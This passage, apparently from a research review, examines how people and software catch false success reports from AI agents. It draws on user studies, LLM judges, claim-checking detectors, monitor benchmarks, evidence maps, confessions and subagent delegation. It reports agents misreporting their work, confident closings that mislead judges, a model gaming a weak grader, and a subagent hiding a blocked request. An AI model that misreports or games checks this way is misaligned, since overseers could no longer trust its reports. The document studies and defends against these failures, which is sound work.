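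The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. Participants then judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Mean time per task |
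|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Linked summary | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The ranking is uncertain because only 12 people took part and each summary came with different tasks. The reasons people gave are more informative. Several who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and one wrote that it was much the same process they would have chosen. But an agent can misread a page while following a sensible plan, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than the page's contents.

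For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification and linked each requirement to the evidence in the trace. Twelve new participants judged answers with this display and with the ordinary one, taking about four minutes per answer. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The paper's average ratings and accuracy imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers.

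Participants caught errors in 230 seconds on average with the new display, instead of 271, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The change in participants' confidence is more worrying.

| What the participant did | Confidence with the ordinary display (out of 7) | Confidence with the new display (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
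| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the ordinary display, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so a low rating was a useful warning to look again. With the new display, that difference disappeared. Of these effects, only the increase in certainty about wrongly accepted answers has a confidence interval that excludes zero, and it barely does (0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations).

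The display had green check marks beside requirements that the agent had met according to its own trace, so a check mark was wrong whenever the trace was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The marks in effect repeated the agent's claim, but people tend to associate check marks with an independent test.

### Supervising the agent while it works

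Users can protect themselves in ways other than catching errors afterwards. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite an experiment, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which 48 participants supervised agents on live websites under four arrangements. These differed in how the work was divided and how closely the person was involved. The arrangement had a more reliable effect on how often participants encountered a problematic action than on whether they corrected one they could see. Plan-based arrangements were associated with fewer problematic actions, but the gains in successful intervention weren't as strong.

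This suggests that a user may gain more by settling the details with the agent beforehand, which Dhanorkar and colleagues call co-planning, than by watching it closely. In interviews by Chen and colleagues, people stepped in when a risky moment seemed to need their judgement. A user who doesn't recognise such a moment won't step in, even if they have kept every control.

Supervising an agent can also distract people from the problems they need to catch. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as defaults that work against the customer. Supervision helped in some ways, but participants had to split their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page, and they became less aware of the manipulation.

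### Changing the wording of the report

All of these experiments changed the work or the display around it, but Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, changed the agent's message. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person sees a target pattern and tells an AI model which piece to place and where. The model chooses from 24 similar pieces and then reports, for example, that it has placed the piece at the top left. The person can't see the board, so her position is close to that of a user who has only a completion report.

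In the experiment, 210 people read these exchanges from the person's side, judged whether the model had chosen the right piece, and indicated how they would respond. When they saw the model's original messages, they accepted 78% of wrong placements and told right placements from wrong ones no better than chance. The original messages were often vague or simply repeated the instruction. For example, if several pieces were pink and the person asked for "the pink piece", the model might confirm that it had placed the pink piece, whichever one it had picked.

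Readers accepted fewer wrong placements when the researchers added a precise description of the piece, because readers could compare the description with the target. The same should apply to other reports. If the agent says "I copied 198 files, dated January to November" instead of "I copied the invoices", the user with the invoices can compare the number of files and their dates with what she knows.

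Acceptance of wrong placements fell furthest, to 36%, when the messages also expressed uncertainty about them. People still accepted 74% of the right ones. This was the best result from any change to a report or display in these experiments, but the researchers used the answer key to decide which placements to express uncertainty about. When they placed the same words according to the model's own uncertainty, readers deferred to the warnings without making better decisions. The model's uncertainty was only slightly higher for wrong placements than for right ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right placement, the wrong one would have the higher uncertainty about 55% of the time.

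An agent that adds "I'm not certain" to its reports therefore helps only if it does so where it is more likely to be wrong. Otherwise, the warnings are false alarms. Poelitz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which such phrases made people less willing to accept an AI system's answers in general, without making their decisions more accurate. The experiment is also limited because each message concerned one move rather than a whole task, and participants' choices had no consequences.

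### How far the results carry over

The 39% from the silent-defect experiment could be too low for people who care about the result, or too high for people who aren't being watched or whose agents fail less often. The experiment can't show which bias is larger. Participants had no stake in the code, and one remarked that the tasks felt low-stakes and so didn't seem to need much effort. A developer whose customers will see the wrong bill has more reason to test a refund. But participants also wore glasses that recorded their gaze, rated their own thoroughness after every task and knew that the tests were incomplete. Half of the passing code they saw was faulty, which is much worse than most of the rates measured for agents on ordinary tasks, so they had more reminders to be suspicious than someone whose agent is wrong one time in ten.

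The tasks were also short, each involving one function with written requirements. A large project has far more code to read and may have no written requirements. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich mention a small study in which four software engineers became less engaged with a coding assistant's output as the task went on, which would make checking worse on long tasks. But developers also use what they build, and within days may run into a defect that a participant would never have found in ten minutes.

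The researchers chose and planted six defects that the supplied tests would miss. All were logic errors inside a function. None resembled the errors of the agent that pushed its work to the wrong copy of a project, or the one that reported on an old version of a service. Users might catch those errors more easily, because they need only look in the right place, or less easily, because they may not think to look. The defects in the browser studies came from real runs of the agent, and participants in the last of those studies still missed 11 of 24. That makes it less likely that planting explains the misses, though the researchers did choose which runs to use.

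Dissanayake and colleagues call for studies of naturally occurring failures in larger projects, with current agents. The field recordings suggested earlier would show what users open and run after a report. They could be used for such a study if experts also audited a random sample of the reports without knowing what the developers had done. If 10% of the reports were false, the experts would need to audit about 700 to find as many failures as the laboratory study had.

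Some of the objections would be cheaper to test. Researchers could repeat the experiment and pay half the participants a substantial bonus for each solution that meets every requirement. They could also vary the share of faulty code from one in two to one in twenty, to see whether people check less well when faults are rare. Measuring the after-effect of a visible failure would take a larger study. If the true rates are 39% without a recent failure and 50% just after one, researchers would need about 320 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

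## Having software check the report

A user who receives dozens of success reports a day can't run a targeted check on each one, but a program could do some of the checking. The available programs read different material, so they miss different errors.

| Check | What it reads | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted test of the end state | The files, records or settings the agent was supposed to change | Any requirement that nobody wrote into the script, and how the agent reached the result |
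| Second model that judges the transcript | The user's request, the agent's messages and its tool calls | Failures that look like successes in the transcript |
| Detector that compares claims with the log | Each claim and the log entries that bear on it | Gaps the report doesn't mention, and faults that left no trace in the log |
| Report with links to its evidence | The log, which a program sorts so that the user can look up each claim | Wrong or missing links, unless the user opens the records |
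| Separate confession by the agent | The agent's own answer and instructions | Mistakes the agent didn't notice |

### Testing the end state

A script could compare the files in the shared folder with the 212 invoices listed in the accounting software and print the names of any that are missing. The script doesn't use the agent's report, so the report's wording can't influence the result. Writing the script might take an hour, but running it takes almost no effort. For a job that the agent does every week, the script is worth running even if false reports are rare.

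The script checks only what its author thought to check. It would pass a folder in which 14 of the files had the right names but were empty, or a folder the accountant had no permission to open.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes SilentSwap, a set of faults that ordinary tests miss. SilentSwap is part of AgentMonBench, the researchers' benchmark for programs that monitor coding agents. To build it, they made five changes to the code of each of 100 software tasks. Every change broke documented behavior, but the project's existing tests still passed. For example, a change might make a scoring program accept answers similar to the correct one when it should accept only exact matches. For each change, the researchers also wrote a test that the original code passed and the altered code failed, so a targeted test could have found every fault. They kept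 only changes that the existing tests missed, so SilentSwap can't show how often tests miss a fault.

A test can also pass for a reason the user doesn't expect. In one case study, an agent ran a supplied check of the connection to an outside service. All four parts passed, and the agent reported that it had verified the connection. But the program had reused a saved response instead of making a live request.

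A test of the end state also doesn't check how the agent got there. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani cites research by Cao and colleagues on tau-bench, an earlier version of tau2-bench, which found that 27–78% of the runs graded as successes had broken a procedure, for example by skipping a required policy check. This would matter to a company whose agent issues refunds, though perhaps not to someone who only wants her files copied.

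### Asking a second model

If nobody can write a script to check the outcome, another language model can judge from the transcript whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on 295 tau2-bench runs. Each judge output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence rating. Advani converted these into a score for how likely the run was to have failed.

He summarised the scores with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

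| Judge | Full transcript | Without the closing message | Only user requests and tool output | Full transcript plus the grading criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not tested |

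Two other prompts, a checklist and an instruction to go through the transcript turn by turn, did no better. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65. Three of the judges did little better than guessing even when they had the grading criteria's list of actions the agent should have taken.

Advani blames confident closing language. Three of the judges rated failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "completed", on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent closed with a confident message than when it admitted failure. He also had a model rewrite honest admissions as confident claims of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each then changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

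So the wording can mislead a judge, but it doesn't explain most of the poor performance. When the judges no longer saw the closing message, four of the five improved, by at most 0.08, and DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse. Removing everything the agent had written didn't help much either. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* similarly found that an agent's final message didn't make judges more lenient on average. The judges may have been bad at working out from a series of tool calls whether a refund or booking was right. They may also have been missing some of the evidence. Advani cut tool results to 300 characters when he prepared transcripts for another program, and the judges may have read the same shortened text.

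#### A cheaper program that counts words

That other program was a simple classifier that learned from graded runs which words and pairs of words tend to appear in false successes. On tasks it hadn't seen in training, its AUROC was 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. Advani reports that the best judge caught only 13% at the same flag rate.

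That comparison is unfair to the judge. The published figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with nearly half in the judge's. When nearly half the runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch only about a fifth of the false ones. But the classifier would still do better in a fair comparison. Suppose a company receives 1,000 success reports, 70 of them false, and has staff review 100. The classifier would pick out about 50 of the false reports, while the best judge would pick out about 10, based on its error rates.

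The classifier's advantage depends on having graded runs from the same kind of work. When it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67. A simpler version's AUROC recovered to 0.83 after Advani added 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain. A company that handles thousands of refunds could collect such examples, but the user with the invoices probably couldn't.

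Advani also reports an AUROC of 0.95 for a classifier on AppWorld, where no judge exceeded 0.54. These figures don't show how well the classifier or the judges would help a user check a report of success, because all the AppWorld runs in that comparison had failed. The classifier was separating agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, which a user can do by reading the report. The judges assessed whether each task was complete, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

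### Comparing each claim with the log

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which checks a report one claim at a time. It uses GPT-6 Astra to find the checkable claims, compare them with the records of the agent's work up to that point, and label each one faithful or unfaithful, with evidence. Its instructions draw on their four categories of unfaithful claim. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

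On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, FaithDetector caught 86.98% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.93% of its flags were correct. The plain question caught 59.71%, and 78.75% of its flags were correct. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the reader scrolls down, but the code loaded them only when the reader pressed a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the claim, while the plain question turned up nothing clearly wrong in the agent's summary.

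These results don't contradict Advani's, because the two tests measured different things. His judges decided whether a whole task had succeeded, and their answers were scored against the final state of a database. FaithDetector judged only whether the records supported a particular claim, and was scored against the judgments of people who had read those records. The researchers also left out claims that the records couldn't settle. Suppose an agent refunds the right amount to the wrong card and reports, "I issued the refund." The log supports that claim, so FaithDetector could correctly accept it even though the task failed.

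Advani's judges were also considerably older models than GPT-6 Astra. For a checker that only flags or doesn't flag, the AUROC is (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate)/2, which gives 0.92 for FaithDetector and 0.78 for the plain question. Even the plain question therefore did better than any of Advani's judges, so the special instructions account for only part of the gap. The rest could come from the newer model or the easier question, and neither study can separate the two.

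FaithDetector can also be too strict. In one case, an agent reported that installing some packages had generated a file listing their exact versions. The file hadn't existed beforehand, the installation had succeeded, and creating the file is a normal part of installing. The annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked that the file existed.

A bigger weakness is that FaithDetector starts from the report's claims, so it may flag nothing in an accurate report that doesn't mention the 14 missing invoices. The annotators also used the same records as FaithDetector to judge claims, so Yang and colleagues warn that the two may share some errors.

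### The detector as a new alarm

A user who runs a detector on her agent's reports has installed an alarm in the ordinary sense. It sounds when it flags a claim and is silent when it doesn't. The published percentages for FaithDetector imply these counts:

| | Unfaithful | Faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 421 | 42 | 463 |
| Not flagged | 63 | 1,830 | 1,893 |
| Total | 484 | 1,872 | 2,356 |

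The PPV is 90.9% and the NPV is 96.7%. By Meyer's norm, the PPV should determine how readily she acts on a flag, and the NPV how far she relies on an unflagged claim. Without the detector, 20.5% of the claims she reads would be unfaithful. With it, 3.3% of the unflagged claims are unfaithful. If she used the plain question instead, that share would be 9.8%.

But she reads whole reports, which averaged nearly six claims. If errors are independent, a report with six claims, none of them flagged, has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.967⁶) of containing at least one unfaithful claim.

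The errors are probably not independent. Unfaithful claims cluster in some reports, and a detector that misreads one line of a log may misjudge every claim that depends on it. If missed claims always came six to a report, only 3.3% of such reports would contain any. The true figure is probably between 3.3% and 18%. Clustering makes a clean report more likely to be entirely right, but the exceptions contain several errors each.

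A missing alarm is ambiguous in another way. Yang and colleagues counted a claim as unflagged whenever FaithDetector raised no alarm about it. These claims include ones it checked and accepted, and could also include ones it never checked.

The predictive values would change with a different agent. If only 2% of an agent's claims were unfaithful and the detector's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only 44% of its flags would be correct, while the NPV would rise to 99.7%. The alarm experiments suggest that frequent false flags might then lead the user to recheck unflagged claims too, even though those claims would be more trustworthy than before. She could also rely too much on the detector. If she used to open the folder before writing to her accountant and stops because the detector found nothing, she has replaced an independent check with one that reads only the agent's words and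 records.

### Alerts about decisions

Sun and colleagues measured false alarms from monitors that do more than check claims. For FeedbackTrace, part of AgentMonBench, they took real coding sessions from SWE-chat and cut each one off just before the user objected to something. The monitor had to find the decision the agent should have asked the user about, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup.

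They also developed the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which organises the material for a monitor. It uses fixed rules, with no language model, to group related pieces of evidence and link them. In a separate test, three monitors used these graphs to decide whether a sample contained anything the user should know about. The test used 100 samples from each part of the benchmark, half of which contained something the user should know about.

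| Monitor, with the graph | SilentSwap: hits | SilentSwap: false alarms | FeedbackTrace: hits | FeedbackTrace: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86% | 58% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 22% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 76% | 12% | 54% | 16% |

The graph raised the hit rate in all nine comparisons, which included a third part of the benchmark, and lowered the false-alarm rate in eight. But GPT-5.6 Luna still flagged almost every real session, so its 94% hit rate is misleading without its false-alarm rate. If one session in ten contained a decision worth raising, an alert from Luna would be right 11% of the time, compared with 10% for flagging sessions at random. An alert from GLM-5.3 would be right 27% of the time.

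Sun and colleagues also examined why monitors failed when they used the graph. In most cases, the monitor had the relevant evidence in front of it. One of the two models that scored the answers found this in 69–77% of the failures to locate a change in SilentSwap and in every failure in FeedbackTrace. The other model's scores were similar.

People in the silent-defect experiment had nearly the opposite problem, since they usually understood the evidence once they had it. This may mean software should gather the evidence and let the user judge it. But the comparison is loose, because those people saw a wrong output from a short function, while the monitors had to interpret source code or long transcripts.

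### Reports that carry their evidence

A program can also leave the verdict to the user and make the evidence easier to find. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that runs alongside a coding agent and turns the session into a linked map. The user starts from a claim in the final report, follows a link marked "supports" to the work behind it, and opens the original command, file or table. Other links show which step produced a file and which test checked it.

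In the invoice example, a map like this could link the claim that all 212 invoices are in the folder to the copying commands, whose output contains the 14 errors. She would still have to open the output and read it.

In one of two sessions Kim and colleagues use to illustrate the tool, an agent added a function to a software library that finds routes through networks. The code passed a first round of tests. The agent then looked up how similar functions handle a missing point in the network, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. In its final report, the agent mentioned one passing run. The map showed the user which behaviour each run had tested, and therefore how much the agent's claim of completion covered.

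The tool copies the session records into the lowest layer of the map by fixed rules. A language model builds everything above that, including the links, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge can be incomplete or wrong. A "supports" link is therefore another model-generated claim, and it could reassure a user who doesn't follow it, much as the green check marks may have done in the browser-agent study. The tool keeps the original records visible for this reason. Making some of the links by fixed rules instead, as Sun and colleagues do in their graphs, would remove some of the guesswork.

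### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get a more candid account from the model itself. After the model answers, the software asks it for a separate report, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. During training, a grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault never lowers the reward for the main answer.

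In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In the confession, it wrote that it hadn't met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and didn't confess was 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all runs, not of violations or of clean confessions. If the model broke an instruction in half of the runs and never confessed to a violation it hadn't committed, 8.8% of violations would go unconfessed and 8.1% of clean confessions would be wrong.

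In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately trained a model with a weak grader that it could fool. The model's main answers got worse while appearing to improve, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every violation. This suggests that a separate reward for honesty can keep working even when the main reward teaches the model to cheat. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little training.

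Nearly all the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A confession is therefore most useful for exposing skipped work and shortcuts that the agent knows about. If the agent took "invoices" to mean only PDF files, it probably wouldn't confess to anything. A confession is also the agent's own account, so it isn't an independent check.

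### Claims passed on from subagents

A main agent that gives parts of a task to subagents receives completion reports about work it didn't see, just as the user does. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, for example, can pass these reports on unchecked.

*Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes how information gets lost between agents in AI systems that search the web to answer questions. In one case, a main agent told a subagent to get economic growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site's rules for automated visitors blocked the page, but the subagent didn't report this, so the main agent kept sending requests that failed in the same way. Main agents also sometimes rejected correct answers. One subagent reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, which was right, but the main agent overruled it because it remembered 2022. Both problems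 were more common with delegation than when one agent did all the work.

A report can also start to sound more certain as it passes between agents. In the case of the program that played no sound, a guess passed from one agent to another was then stated as fact.

A detector that reads only the main agent's log can miss false claims passed on from a subagent. If a subagent reads 30 of its 50 files but reports that it read them all, the main agent's log contains that claim, and the final report matches it. The detector would need the subagent's own log to find the error. A script that tests the end state avoids this problem because it checks the result, regardless of which agent did the work.

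### Whether any of this changes what users decide

None of these studies tested whether a tool leads users to accept fewer false reports. Yang and colleagues state that FaithDetector's effect on people's decisions remains to be tested. Kim and colleagues give two worked examples. Advani measured how many false successes would reach a reviewer, not how many the reviewer would recognise.

Sun and colleagues ran the coding agent Codex twice on each of five research tasks, once with their review tool and once without. With the tool, Codex raised problems that it otherwise missed or mentioned only afterwards. In one task, it found that 8 of 80 extra training examples came from the data meant for testing the model, and it decided on its own to drop a result that it had presented as an improvement in the run without the tool. In another task, Codex asked the user whether accuracy or recall mattered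 more, and the user chose accuracy. Without the tool, Codex had chosen accuracy by itself. One pair of runs for each of five tasks is too few to show how often the tool would help.

Among other displays, the warnings that Poelitz and colleagues tested improved people's decisions only when the researchers used the answer key to place them. FaithDetector's flags are much closer to the answer key than to a model's own uncertainty, so they may well help. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display, which linked requirements to evidence, didn't help people catch more wrong answers and may have made them overconfident.

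A useful experiment would give people reports with flags, with links to the evidence, or with neither, and let them open the finished work before deciding whether the task is done. The researchers would need to include errors that the detector misses and record how often each group finds them. If people with flags catch more of the flagged errors but open the work less often, they could miss more of the unflagged ones. The detector's net effect would then depend on how many errors it misses.
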